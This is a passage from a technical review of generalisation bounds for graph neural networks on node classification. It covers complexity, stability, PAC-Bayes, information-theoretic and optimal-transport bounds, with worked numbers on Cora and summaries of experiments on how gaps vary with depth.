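The second term has a similar problem. In the appendix, the bound for the first layer multiplies this term by (1/m + 1/u), which is 1/133 on Cora, but the theorem omits the factor. Restoring it gives a term of order (1/m + 1/u)√(n ln n) for one layer of S_row on binary features. The proof also does not justify dividing by √F, and duplicating a feature would not make a class simpler.

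Tang and Liu's own bound has nearly the same rate, (1/m + 1/u)√n, multiplied by quantities that depend on the architecture and the number of training steps. As n grows, both bounds shrink if the labelled share stays constant, but grow like √n/m if the number of labels stays fixed. For 140 labels and a million nodes, (1/m + 1/u)√n is 7.1, so their bound does not solve the problem of scarce labels on a large graph either.

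### Comparison with experiments

Esser and colleagues compared measured errors with only the trend of their bound, because the bound's values lie outside the range from 0 to 1. They ran experiments on Cora and on random graphs from a two-community block model, in which links are more likely within a community than between communities. The random graphs had 500 nodes and 100 labels by default.

On both, the error fell sharply as the first labels were added and then levelled off, and it changed little with graph size. In the block model, the error rose when the communities in the links matched the groups in the features more closely, as the bound predicts. This is surprising, because agreement between links and features should make the task easier. Esser and colleagues suggest that a mismatch may prevent overfitting. Cora has no known alignment to vary, so they added noise to its features and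 reported similar behaviour.

The bound predicts the effect of depth less well. It grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the measured error rose clearly up to three layers and then more slowly. The bound correctly predicted that feeding the original features back into every layer reduces the error, and that feeding back a larger share of them reduces the error further. Agreement on trends is weak evidence for a bound, since almost any bound falls with m and rises with depth. Ayday and colleagues, whose review shares an author with the theorem, call such bounds loose and point out that they do not account for training and cannot explain why accuracy drops so sharply in very deep GNNs.

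Oono and Suzuki (2020) had earlier dealt with depth by changing the model. In *Optimization and Generalization Analysis of Transduction through Gradient Boosting*, they studied multi-scale GNNs, which combine outputs computed after different numbers of averaging steps. Gradient boosting builds such a model by adding simple predictors one at a time, each chosen to approximate the direction in which the training loss falls fastest. If the approximations are good enough, the training error falls as predictors are added. Combining this with transductive Rademacher complexity gives a bound on test error that can improve with more averaging steps. Vasileiou and colleagues list this work in their survey among the transductive analyses of node prediction. Tang and Liu point out that the analysis relies on the boosting procedure and may not carry over to stochastic gradient descent, the usual way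 to train a GNN.

### Fast rates

The terms so far shrink no faster than 1/√m. A rate close to 1/m is possible when some predictor in the class makes no mistakes, and a short argument shows why. Suppose a predictor is wrong on k of the n nodes. The probability that none of these nodes ends up in the training set is at most (1 − k/n)^m, which is at most exp(−mk/n). A union bound over the (en/d)^d possible labellings then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor with zero training error satisfies

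R_n ≤ ( d ln(en/d) + ln(1/δ) ) / m.

Its test error is n/u times its R_n. For a two-topic collection the size of Cora, with d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the test error is 0.52 with 140 labels and 0.11 with 1,000.

Local complexity extends the idea to classes without a perfect predictor. A global bound has to allow for fluctuations in the training error of every predictor in the class, including bad ones that training would never produce. These fluctuations are smaller for good predictors. With 140 labels, the training error has a standard deviation of about 0.042 for a fixed predictor that is wrong on half the nodes and 0.008 for one that is wrong on 1%.

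In *Localized Complexities for Transductive Learning*, Tolstikhin, Blanchard and Kloft (2014) used this to bound the excess risk, which is the trained predictor's test error minus the lowest test error in the class. For each predictor, let f be its loss at a node minus the loss at that node of the predictor that is best over all n nodes. They assume that the average of f² is at most B times the average of f, for some constant B. A predictor that is nearly as good as the best one must then make nearly the same errors. If the best predictor makes no errors, then under 0-1 loss f is always 0 or 1, so the assumption holds with B = 1.

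The analysis then covers only predictors whose average f² is at most r. Let ψ(r) be B times an upper bound on the largest deviation expected among them. The bound depends on the fixed point r*, where ψ(r*) = r*. For example, if ψ(r) = √(rd/m), then r* = d/m. With d = 10 and m = 1,000, r* is 0.01, whereas a global bound of order √(d/m) gives 0.1.

Their bound on the excess risk contains one fixed point for the training set, multiplied by n/u, and one for the test set, multiplied by n/m. The second multiplier is large when labels are scarce. If the fixed points shrink only like one over the square root of the sample size, the bound scales as (√n)/m, so a graph with a million nodes needs far more than 1,000 labels for the bound to be small. The constants are also large. In the version that suits small m, each fixed point is also multiplied by more than 900/B.

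Yang (2023), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning by Transductive Local Complexity*, removed the multipliers n/u and n/m. For any m and u, the excess risk is at most of order

r_{u,m} + r* + log₂(4 min(m, u)/δ) · x / min(m, u),

with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−x) − 3δ, where r_{u,m} and r* are both fixed points. In September 2026 Yang removed the logarithm from the last term and the 3δ from the failure probability. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.01, the logarithm was 18.6. The last term now has the same form as in the standard inductive bound.

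If the class has VC dimension d and contains a perfect predictor, and u ≥ m ≥ d ≥ 2, the newer theorem bounds the test error of a predictor with zero training error by a constant times

d ln(em/d)/m + x/m,

with probability at least 1 − e^(−x). The short argument above has ln(en/d) instead of ln(em/d), so its bound gets worse as unlabelled nodes are added. For 194 million nodes, the size of VK's graph, with 10,000 labels and d = 10, the logarithm falls from 17.8 to 7.9. Yang had already achieved this part of the improvement in the earlier paper.

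The rate can be improved only slightly. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (2016) shows that for every learning algorithm there are problems on which its error is at least of order d/m, even though a perfect predictor exists. Yang quotes the bound as (d − 1)/(16m) for m ≥ 9. The upper bound exceeds this order by a factor of ln(em/d), which Yang's earlier paper removes for a learner that randomises its predictions. The lower bound almost matches the one for independent samples, so in the worst case the learner gains essentially nothing from seeing the test features. This answers Derbeko and colleagues' open question of whether transduction is easier, at least for classes in general. Minimax results for GNNs also assume a model of how the graph and the labels arise.

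Applying Yang's theorem to a GNN would require fixing the class before drawing the labels, so the width could not be tuned on any of those labels. Training would have to reach zero error, and the class would have to contain a perfect predictor, which is impossible in the five-paper example if a and b have different topics. A richer class is more likely to contain a perfect predictor, but it also has a higher VC dimension d, and the theorem requires at least d labelled nodes and at least as many unlabelled ones. A linear one-layer GCN on Cora's 1,433 word features can have a VC dimension of up to 1,433. At that dimension the theorem would require at least 2,866 papers, and Cora has 2,708.

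## Bounds that depend on how the model is trained

A uniform-convergence bound covers every setting of a GNN's weights, but training starts from weights chosen without looking at any labels. The network is a fixed predictor at that point, so with 140 labels on Cora its one-sided bound is 0.106, however rich the class is. After one small step, the weights depend only slightly on the labels, and the bound should be only slightly worse. The VC bound for the same network is 2.4 throughout training. A bound based on how strongly the trained weights depend on the choice of labelled nodes can therefore be much tighter, at least early in training.

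### Swapping one label

Suppose we train a model on 140 labelled Cora papers, then hide one of their labels, reveal another paper's label instead and retrain from the same initial weights. The features and links stay the same. Let β be the largest change in the loss at any node, over all splits and all such swaps. El-Yaniv and Pechyony introduced this transductive version of uniform stability in 2006.

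A small β makes the average gap small. Pick a random split, then a random labelled node i and a random unlabelled node j. The average gap is the expected loss at j minus the expected loss at i. If i and j trade places, the new split is exactly as likely as the old one, so the retrained model's expected loss at j equals the original model's expected loss at i. Therefore

E[R_u − R_m] = E[loss at j when j is unlabelled − loss at j when j is labelled] ≤ β.

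It remains to show that a single draw is close to this average. A swap moves R_u and R_m by at most β each through the retrained weights, and by at most C/m + C/u more because two nodes trade places. The gap therefore changes by at most c = 2β + C/Q, where Q = mu/n. Now reveal the labelled nodes one at a time and track the expected gap given those revealed so far. The i-th node can move this expectation only within a range of c·u/(n − i), and the squares of these ranges add up to about c²Q. Tang and Liu carry out this calculation for fixed predictors in their information-theoretic paper, and it also works for a trained one if the order of the labelled nodes doesn't affect training. Hoeffding's exponential argument then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

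R_u − R_m ≤ β + (2β + C/Q) √( Q ln(1/δ) / 2 ).

With 140 labels on Cora, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, Q is 133 and the right-hand side is 0.106 + 29.2β. Even with zero training error, the bound is below 1 only if β is below 0.031.

Under the 0-1 loss, β is 1 if any swap makes a correct prediction wrong. The theory therefore uses a margin loss, which changes gradually. For two topics, if a swap changes every predicted probability by at most ε, the margin loss changes by at most 2ε/γ. At the largest possible margin, γ = 1, the requirement on Cora becomes ε < 0.015.

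### From one layer to many

*Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Verma and Zhang, 2019) gave the first stability bound for a GCN, which had a single layer. The setting is inductive. Each data point is a node with its neighbours, and Verma and Zhang assume that these neighbourhoods are drawn independently, although on a real graph they overlap.

They run stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using one random example at a time, on two training sets that differ in one example. Let Δ_t be the expected distance between the two sets of weights after t steps. With probability 1/m, a step uses the example that differs and pushes the weights apart by a bounded amount b. Otherwise both runs use the same example, and the distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + a. So

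Δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 + a) Δ_t + b/m, which gives Δ_T ≤ (b/m) · ((1 + a)^T − 1)/a.

Here a is proportional to the learning rate η and to λ², where λ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of S, and b is proportional to η and λ. For the star with 50 leaves, λ is 8.07 for A + I and 1 for S_sym, so normalisation reduces a by a factor of 65. Verma and Zhang summarise the stability constant as O(λ^(2T))/m, but it still depends on T when λ = 1, through the factor (1 + a)^T. With λ and all the other constants set to 1, η = 0.01, 300 steps and 140 labels, their bound on the gap is 8.1.

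The eigenvalue also understates how much a hub receives. Verma and Zhang use it under the assumption that the features in each neighbourhood, taken together, have length 1. If every node in the star has the feature value 1, the hub receives 4.97 under S_sym, although λ is 1.

*Deeper Insights into Deep Graph Convolutional Networks* (2024) applies the same inductive notion of stability to deep GCNs. Cong, Ramezani and Mahdavi (2021), in *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks*, instead work in the transductive setting, with all labelled nodes in every gradient step. After T steps they obtain

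ε = (2ηρG/m) · Σ_{t=1}^{T} (1 + ηJ)^(t−1),

where ρ limits how fast the output changes with the weights, G limits the size of the gradient and J limits how fast the gradient changes. The sum comes from the same recursion as before.

Depth enters through all three constants. A node with d links gives each neighbour a weight of at most 1/√d, so its weights add up to at most √d. If b_W limits the factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector, one layer can enlarge a change in its input by a factor of √d · b_W, and K layers can do so K times over. With d now the largest degree and b_X the largest length of a feature vector, set

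r = √d (1 + b_X) · max(1, √d · b_W)^K.

Then ρ = r, G = (2/γ)(K + 1) r and J = G((K + 2) r + 2). Since J contains r², and the formula raises 1 + ηJ to a power that grows with T, the bound grows much faster with depth than r does. The table uses b_W = b_X = γ = 1, η = 0.01, 140 labels and d = 4. This value of d is Cora's average degree, so it makes the bound look better than it is.

| Layers K | ε after one step | Growth factor 1 + ηJ |
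|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 64 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 2,471 |
| 8 | 2,696 | 1.9 million |

ε limits the change in a probability, so any value above 1 is useless, and the requirement was 0.015. The bound fails at the first step, even for one layer.

The derivation also requires a finite J, but in general none exists, because Cong and colleagues define their GCN with ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. They remark that depth does no harm if b_W ≤ 1, but their formula requires √d · b_W ≤ 1.

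Cong and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than the numerical bound. With dropout and weight decay switched off, GCNs of every depth they tried on Cora reached high training accuracy, though deeper ones needed more steps and did worse on held-out nodes. This fits a generalisation gap that grows with depth better than a loss of expressive power. The poor accuracy of deep GCNs is usually attributed to oversmoothing, the convergence of node vectors towards one another, but if that were the only cause, deep GCNs would fail on their training nodes too.

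However, the effect is much smaller than the bound suggests. On a large citation network from the Open Graph Benchmark, the GCN's test score was 71.0% with two layers, 71.6% with four and 69.4% with sixteen. Other measurements of the effect of depth are not monotonic either. Skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make the bound larger, and Cong and colleagues measured a larger gap with them. Yet at sixteen layers the network with skip connections scored higher than the GCN, at 72.1%, because it fitted the training nodes better.

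### Stochastic gradients and the choice of architecture

In their paper on GNN training, Tang and Liu analyse SGD in the transductive setting and avoid the exponential growth in T. They first limit how far training can carry the weights from their starting point, then apply a complexity measure to the weights within that range. Their assumptions are:

- Feature vectors and weight matrices have bounded size.
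- The activation's slope changes continuously: for inputs a distance x apart, it differs by at most a constant times x^α. They replace ReLU by a slightly smoothed version to meet this condition.
- The gradient times the square root of the learning rate stays bounded, and so does the variance of the stochastic gradients.
- The learning rate at step t is 1/(t + t₀), for a large enough constant t₀.

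For α above 1/2, the gap is then at most of order

L · (1/m + 1/u) √n · √(ln T) · ln(1/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. L is the Lipschitz constant, the most that the loss at a node can change per unit of change in the weights. For α below 1/2 there is a further factor T^(1/2 − α). On Cora, (1/m + 1/u)√n is 0.39 with 140 labels and 0.09 with 30% of the nodes labelled, but the order notation hides constants that include the number of weights.

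Increasing training from 300 to 30,000 steps raises √(ln T) by only a third. The growth is slow mostly because the learning rate shrinks as 1/t, so the steps add up to only about ln T. The theorem doesn't cover training at a constant learning rate, where the weights can move much further.

The bound depends on the architecture through the Lipschitz constant L. For a two-layer GCN, Tang and Liu derive L = 2 c_X c_W ‖S‖_∞², where c_X and c_W bound the features and weights. For SGC, which is a GCN without the activation function, ‖S²‖_∞ replaces ‖S‖_∞². In the star with 50 leaves, ‖S‖_∞² is 24.7 and ‖S²‖_∞ is 3.06. Tang and Liu conclude that linear models can have smaller generalisation gaps because their Lipschitz constants are smaller.

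That conclusion depends on how they estimate the GCN's factor. Because S has no negative entries, and ReLU never enlarges its input and has a slope of at most 1, one can carry the neighbour weights through both layers before taking the maximum. This gives the GCN the same factor as SGC, 3.06. The difference in L comes from bounding the layers separately, so it can't explain a difference in measured gaps.

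The measured differences, given in percentage points of accuracy, are real. Tang and Liu trained each model for 300 iterations with 30% of the nodes labelled and averaged the results over ten random splits. Citeseer is another citation network.

| Model | Cora gap | Cora test accuracy | Citeseer gap | Citeseer test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, 2 layers | 9.8 | 85.9% | 22.1 | 71.8% |
| GCN, 6 layers | 13.5 | 82.5% | 26.5 | 66.7% |
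| GCNII, 2 layers | 7.7 | 82.9% | 14.9 | 73.6% |
| GCNII, 6 layers | 6.2 | 82.9% | 13.5 | 72.9% |
| SGC | 5.3 | 82.4% | 11.5 | 74.4% |
| APPNP | 7.7 | 79.1% | 10.0 | 74.1% |
| GPR-GNN | 8.9 | 87.2% | 19.1 | 73.8% |

GCNII feeds the initial features back into every layer and keeps each weight matrix close to the identity, and its generalisation gap does not grow with depth. APPNP combines different numbers of averaging steps with fixed coefficients, while GPR-GNN learns the coefficients. On Citeseer, the models with the smallest gaps were the most accurate. On Cora, however, GPR-GNN had the best test accuracy despite a larger gap than SGC, APPNP or GCNII, so choosing an architecture by a bound on the gap would have missed the most accurate model.

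All these bounds reduce the graph to one number, such as its largest degree or ‖S‖_∞. In 2025, *On the Interplay between Graph Structure and Learning Algorithms* criticised this as crude and used the graph's whole spectrum instead. It bounds the excess risk of SGD and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), allowing for noisy labels. It also compares regular graphs, where every node has the same number of links, with power-law graphs, where a few hubs have very many.

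For deeper GNNs, the analysis covers only linear layers and shows that depth makes the excess risk increasingly uneven across directions. This can happen because each round of averaging multiplies each pattern of feature values over the nodes by an eigenvalue of S. After four layers, a pattern with eigenvalue 1 is unchanged, while one with eigenvalue 0.5 has shrunk to 1/16 of its original size. Gradient descent on a squared loss then fits the second pattern 256 times more slowly, and a ridge penalty suppresses it more strongly. The effect on the error depends on which patterns the labels follow. A bound that uses only the largest eigenvalue does not reflect this unevenness, since that eigenvalue is 1 at every depth.

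### What the weights reveal about the split

Stability asks about the worst swap. Mutual information gives an average measure of how much the trained weights reveal about which nodes had labels. Write I for this quantity, in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). In their information-theoretic paper, Tang and Liu prove that, up to a factor very close to 1,

|E[R_u − R_m]| ≤ C √( I / (2Q) ).

If training ignores the labels, I is 0. At the other extreme, if training is deterministic and every choice of 140 Cora papers leads to different weights, the weights identify the training set. I is then the logarithm of the number of possible training sets, about 548 nats, and the bound is 1.44. The bound is below 1 only if I is below 266 nats.

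This bound applies to the average over splits. Tang and Liu's version for a single split contains the term I/δ, which makes it looser. With 1 nat of information, the bound on Cora is 0.06 for the average and 0.60 for a single split at δ = 0.05.

Estimating I for thousands of weights is also impractical. Tang and Liu therefore introduce the transductive supersample, which makes the random split in two stages. If half the nodes are to have labels, they first pair up all the nodes at random, then toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which member gets its label. In their example, the pairs are (2, 3) and (1, 4), and the coins select nodes 2 and 4 for training. The result has the same distribution as an ordinary random split, but once the pairs are known, only the independent coin tosses remain random, so methods for independent data apply.

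The weights can also give way to something much simpler. For each pair i, let D_i be the difference between its two losses after training and U_i the coin. Then

|E[R_u − R_m]| ≤ (C/m) Σ_i E √( 2 I(D_i; U_i) ),

where the information is conditional on the pairing. Suppose a model is always right on labelled nodes and wrong on each unlabelled node with probability 0.1. One time in ten, the losses in a pair differ and give away the coin. Otherwise they reveal nothing. The information is 0.1 ln 2 and the bound is 0.37, for a true gap of 0.10. This is loose but not vacuous, even for a model that fits its training labels perfectly.

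Tang and Liu tested three such bounds, based on the predictions, the losses and the loss differences. They used two GNNs, GPR-GNN and GAT (which learns how much weight to give each neighbour), on random graphs and four real ones. Half the nodes were labelled in Cora and Actor, and a third in CiteSeer and Chameleon. They plot the values instead of tabulating them. In matching experiments on images, they report non-vacuous bounds that come closer to the measured gap as labels are added, and describe broadly the same trends for graphs. On the random graphs the three bounds nearly coincided, perhaps because the gap itself was small.

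These values are more a check on the theory than a usable guarantee. Tang and Liu estimated each one from five pairings with 50 coin sequences each, or 250 training runs. Together, those runs reveal every node's label, so anyone computing the bound already has all the labels and could measure the test error directly. The construction also needs u to be a multiple of m, which rules out training with 140 labels on Cora, and the estimates get worse as that multiple grows.

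### PAC-Bayes on a fixed graph

PAC-Bayes bounds don't require retraining on other splits. They apply to a randomised predictor, which draws its weights from a distribution called the posterior. The user may choose the posterior after seeing the training labels, but must fix another distribution, the prior, independently of the split. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior. Tang and Liu prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all posteriors at once, the average gap under the posterior is at most

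λC²/(8Q) + (KL + ln(1/δ))/λ,

again up to a factor close to 1. Here λ is a positive number fixed in advance, unrelated to the eigenvalue above. With the ideal λ the bound equals C √( (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2Q) ), although the ideal value depends on KL, so in practice one pays slightly more to search a grid. For KL = 10 on Cora with 140 labels the ideal value is 0.22. An older bound by Bégin and colleagues, which needs no λ but covers only the 0-1 loss and at least 20 nodes on each side, gives 0.26.

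The prior may use anything that doesn't reveal which nodes are labelled. On a fixed graph this includes the features and links of the test nodes. One could train a GNN to reconstruct the links of the whole graph and centre the prior on the resulting weights, so that later training on labels moves the weights less far from that centre. In the supersample version for 0-1 loss, the prior may also depend on the pairing.

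Suppose the prior is Gaussian noise of standard deviation s around the initial weights, and the posterior is the same noise around the trained weights. If training moves the weights a distance D, then KL = D²/(2s²), so KL = 10 corresponds to D = 4.5s. For the 23,040 weights of Kipf and Welling's network, the noise vector has a typical length of 152s. For the bound to be small, the network would have to keep a low training error under random noise 34 times as large as the distance between its initial and trained weights. Such bounds are therefore tighter at flat minima, where the loss barely changes when the weights do. PAC-Bayes bounds for new graphs and for subgroups of nodes need further assumptions.

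### Is a GNN trained on 140 labels stable?

The first step of the stability argument also implies that β is at least the average gap, because the average gap equals the average change in loss at a node when it gains or loses its label. On Cora with 140 labels, the stability bound is therefore at least 0.106 plus 29.2 times the average gap, so it is vacuous whenever the average gap exceeds 0.031.

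If the training error was close to zero, Kipf and Welling's test error of 18.5% implies a stability bound of at least 5.5. More labels don't solve the problem, because the multiplier grows with √Q. For the two-layer GCN that Tang and Liu trained with 30% of Cora's labels, the measured gap of 9.8 points implies a bound of at least 5.8. A sharper second step could reduce the multiplier, but β would remain.

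Under the margin loss, the bound is still vacuous for a model that fits its labels well if even one test error is possible. Suppose training always classifies every labelled node correctly with margin γ, but for some split the model gets an unlabelled node j wrong. Swapping j into the labelled set reduces the margin loss at j from 1 to 0, so β is 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

Verma and Zhang measured a form of stability directly. They altered one training example, trained a one-layer model for 100 epochs from the same starting weights and random seeds, and tracked the distance between the two weight vectors on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, a third citation network. With normalised S, the distance fell for a while but soon settled at a fixed value. Without normalisation, it grew large. Their bound predicts growth throughout, and they call it pessimistic. β is a maximum over all splits and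 swaps and concerns losses instead of weights, so the distance after one alteration does not measure it. Repeated swaps and retraining can only give a lower limit on β. Tang and Liu say the Lipschitz constants are challenging to estimate precisely, and use upper bounds instead.

Average accuracy can vary much less than β suggests, as it did across Kipf and Welling's random splits of Cora. Uniform stability measures only the largest change, while individual predictions may change a great deal from split to split and their average hardly change.

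## Bounds computed from the learned features

Complexity bounds account for every set of weights a network could have, and stability bounds account for the worst swap of labels. Neither uses the vectors that the trained network computes. If a GNN gives labelled and unlabelled papers on the same topic similar vectors, a classifier that uses those vectors and is right about the labelled papers is probably right about the unlabelled ones too. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as possible, can turn this idea into a bound.

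Below, the encoder is the part of the network that computes the node vectors, and the classifier is the part that turns each vector into a score for every topic.

### Wasserstein distance

Take two sets of nodes and treat each as a pile of earth with total mass 1, divided equally among the vectors in the set. The Wasserstein distance W is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is mass times distance:

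W = min over T of Σ_ij T_ij ‖z_i − z_j‖.

Here z_i is the vector of node i, and the plan T moves mass T_ij from node i in the first set to node j in the second.

For a one-dimensional example, score each of the five papers by its plain average for "neuron" minus that for "genome". Papers a and b score 0.67, c scores 0.25, d scores −0.67 and e scores −1. Suppose a and e have labels, so each holds half the mass, while b, c and d must each receive a third. On a line, the cheapest plan keeps the mass in order:

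- e sends 1/3 to d over a distance of 0.33, and its remaining 1/6 to c over 1.25.
- a sends 1/6 to c over 0.42, and 1/3 to b over 0.

The total work is 0.11 + 0.21 + 0.07 + 0 = 0.39.

If the loss depends only on a node's position and changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving the labelled pile onto the unlabelled one changes the average loss by at most L·W. The gap is therefore at most L·W. But two papers at the same position can have different topics and therefore different losses, so we have to apply the argument to each topic separately.

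*Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues, 2021) used this argument for independent samples. Its complexity term contains the expected Wasserstein distance between two random samples from the same class. In d > 2 dimensions, this distance may shrink only like m^(−1/d). At that rate, a thousand times as many labels would reduce it by only about 10% for 64-dimensional vectors. If the vectors form a few tight clusters, the distance shrinks like 1/√m.

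### The transductive version

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Transductive Generalization via Optimal Transport and Its Application to Graph Node Classification*, adapted the bound to a fixed collection of nodes. A node's margin is the score of its correct topic minus the highest other score. R_m^γ is the share of labelled nodes whose margin is at most γ, so a correct prediction with a small margin counts as a full error here. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the split,

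R_u − R_m^γ ≤ (1/γ) Σ_c M_c · E[ (m_c/m) W_c ] + E[ Σ_c |u_c/u − m_c/m| ] + ε.

The expectations are over random re-splits of the same nodes into parts of m and u nodes, with every node's vector fixed. In each re-split, m_c and u_c are the numbers of nodes of topic c in the two parts, and W_c is the Wasserstein distance between those two groups. M_c is the largest change in the classifier's margin for topic c per unit of distance, over all pairs of nodes drawn from the labelled nodes of topic c together with all the unlabelled nodes.

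The first term is small if each topic forms a tight cluster and the classifier changes slowly across it. It doesn't depend on the scale of the vectors, since making them all ten times longer multiplies W_c by ten and divides M_c by ten. The second term accounts for class imbalance, because a random split rarely gives both parts the same mix of topics. The last term, ε, is the usual error term for a random split.

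With 30% of Cora labelled and δ = 0.05, the imbalance term is 0.079 and ε is 0.051. With 140 labels they are 0.163 and 0.106. (The imbalance term could be half as large, because the differences in class shares sum to zero and no loss exceeds 1.)

Calculating W_c exactly requires the test labels. Park and colleagues therefore use both an oracle that has all the labels and an estimate that drops the original test nodes from every re-split. They average over four re-splits, which takes a second or two on Cora.

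### What depth does to the classes

Park and colleagues derive the effect of depth most cleanly for SGC, whose encoder simply multiplies the features by S_sym a total of K times. Split the features into a part proportional to √(d_i + 1) at each node i, where d_i is its degree, and a remainder. Multiplying by S_sym leaves the first part unchanged and shrinks the remainder by a factor of ρ or less, where ρ is the largest absolute value among the other eigenvalues. So for any two sets of nodes,

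W ≤ C₁ · W_deg + C₂ · ρ^K,

where W_deg is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets' values of √(d_i + 1), and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on K. For the five papers ρ is 0.79, so eight layers reduce the last term to 16% of its original size.

The degree term stays, so two sets with different degrees may never merge, however many layers there are. ρ is below 1 only if the graph is connected. Cora consists of dozens of separate pieces, so its ρ is 1 and the formula gives no shrinkage, although Park and colleagues measured some. For a GCN, the right-hand side gains a factor b_W^K, where b_W limits how far a weight matrix can stretch a vector, so the distances may grow instead.

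The inequality applies equally to nodes of one topic and to nodes of different topics. Suppose that a, b and c are "neuron" papers and d and e are "genome" papers. Repeating the plain average on their scores gives these distances:

| Rounds of averaging | Between a and c | Between d and e | Between the two topics (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
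| 8 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Tighter topics reduce W_c, but as the topics approach each other, the classifier must either have a smaller margin or change faster. Park and colleagues prove that M_c is at least γ divided by the distance between the labelled nodes of topic c whose margin is at least γ and the test nodes that the classifier assigns to another topic. For SGC on Cora, this distance fell from 0.182 with one layer to 0.055 with 32, while M_c rose from 440 to 1,603.

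The bound grows with depth if the classifier steepens faster than the distances shrink, and falls if it steepens more slowly. From four rounds to eight, all the distances in the table shrink by about 60%, so a classifier that became 2.5 times steeper would leave the bound almost unchanged. The theory allows the gap to rise and then fall with depth but doesn't predict where it will turn. For SGC on Cora and CiteSeer, the measured gap rose and then fell, whereas the stability bound only grows. In additional tests on two heterophilic graphs, the gap rose and then fell in one of four cases, SGC on one of the graphs, and only fell in the other three. At great depth, a small gap may only mean that the network does badly on all nodes.

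This account also explains why overall measures of oversmoothing can predict accuracy poorly. They measure how close all the vectors are to each other, whereas a classifier depends on how close nodes of the same topic are compared with nodes of different topics. *Position* (2026) tested a plain GCN and three variants designed to prevent oversmoothing, with 2 to 64 layers. The variants mostly prevented it, but their accuracy did not improve significantly with depth. For the plain GCN, falling accuracy coincided with converging vectors only in a few places, such as at eight layers on Cora.

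*The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (2025) attributes the failure of deep GNNs mainly to vanishing gradients, which leave the early layers with almost no training signal. Its evidence includes earlier experiments in which repeated averaging, without learned weights between rounds, did not significantly reduce accuracy. This explanation concerns training error, so a bound on the generalisation gap can't test it.

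Kelesis (2025), however, found in *Analyzing the Effect of Embedding Norms and Singular Values to Oversmoothing* that oversmoothing increases with both the number of weight matrices and the number of averaging steps, and proposed choosing the two numbers separately. With less oversmoothing, deep networks beat shallow ones on some tasks. *Exact Generalisation Error Exposes Benchmarks Skew Graph Neural Networks Success (or Failure)* (2025) treats each layer as a filter. Additional layers suppress more of the patterns that differ sharply between neighbours, and skip connections reduce this effect. Those patterns are often noise under homophily but may carry information about the labels under heterophily, so the same smoothing can help on one graph and hurt on another.

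### Does the bound follow the measured gap?

Park and colleagues tested this on five homophilic and four heterophilic graphs, with five architectures. For each pair of graph and architecture, they trained 18 models, combining encoders of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers with classifiers of 1, 2 or 4 layers. They labelled a random 30% of the nodes and trained for 500 epochs. They calculated the rank correlation between the bound and the measured gap, which is 1 if the 18 models are in the same order on both and −1 if the orders are opposite.

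The baselines were the older PAC-Bayes bound of Bégin and colleagues and, for SGC and GCN only, the Rademacher bound of Esser and colleagues. The table gives the median over the nine graphs, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. The transport column gives the estimate that uses no test labels.

| Architecture | Transport bound | PAC-Bayes | Rademacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGC | 0.81 (0.17 to 0.98) | 0.70 (0.10 to 0.82) | −0.77 (−0.97 to −0.04) |
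| GCN | 0.61 (0.09 to 0.92) | −0.87 (−0.96 to −0.65) | 0.20 (−0.82 to 0.48) |
| GCNII | 0.71 (−0.24 to 0.80) | −0.25 (−0.55 to 0.31) | not applicable |
| GAT | 0.82 (0.32 to 0.95) | −0.90 (−0.93 to −0.61) | not applicable |
| GraphSAGE | 0.90 (0.32 to 0.94) | −0.66 (−0.89 to −0.13) | not applicable |

The transport bound has a positive correlation in 44 of the 45 cases, and the correlation reaches 0.7 in 31. The correlation is negative for the PAC-Bayes bound in 33 of 45 cases and for the Rademacher bound in 13 of 18. The oracle does only slightly better than the estimate, so not having the test labels makes little difference here.

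Weak correlations occur with more than one architecture and type of graph. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages, the correlation is −0.24 for GCNII and 0.09 for GCN. On Computers, a graph of products that people buy together, it is 0.17 for SGC and 0.23 for GCN. For 18 independent models, a correlation below about 0.47 would be compatible with chance, and eight of the 45 correlations are below that.

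The PAC-Bayes medians for GCN and GAT are strongly negative. Reversing the PAC-Bayes order would change them to 0.87 and 0.90, which is better than the transport bound's 0.61 and 0.82. Nobody could rely on this in advance, because the sign is different for SGC, but it suggests that much of the variation in the gap is a simple trend with depth. The 18 models differ only in their numbers of layers, so the experiment gives little information about width, learning rate or the number of labels. It also leaves out the newer PAC-Bayes and information-theoretic bounds of Tang and Liu.

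Park and colleagues also added a smoothed version of the first term to the training loss as a penalty. Test accuracy rose in 32 of 36 combinations of graph and architecture. The largest gain was on Roman-empire, a heterophilic graph of words from a Wikipedia article, where a GCN's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 64.7%. In paired tests over five random seeds, 11 of 16 gains were statistically significant. Accuracy fell slightly in three of the four cases on Amazon-ratings, where the networks could not fit the training labels even without the penalty.

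Most of the benefit came from the transport distance. Penalising that alone raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 83.7% to 85.4%, compared with 84.6% for the full penalty. Penalising M_c alone reduced accuracy on all three heterophilic graphs in that comparison, probably because a classifier has to change quickly where topics are mixed. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network in training, did better than the penalty on Roman-empire, at 69.2%, and adding the penalty to dropout gained another 2.2 points. These results support pulling nodes of the same topic together, but the penalty could work even if the theorem behind it were wrong.

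### Two errors in the proof

The theorem claims to cover all encoders and classifiers at once, including trained ones. The proof establishes less than this.

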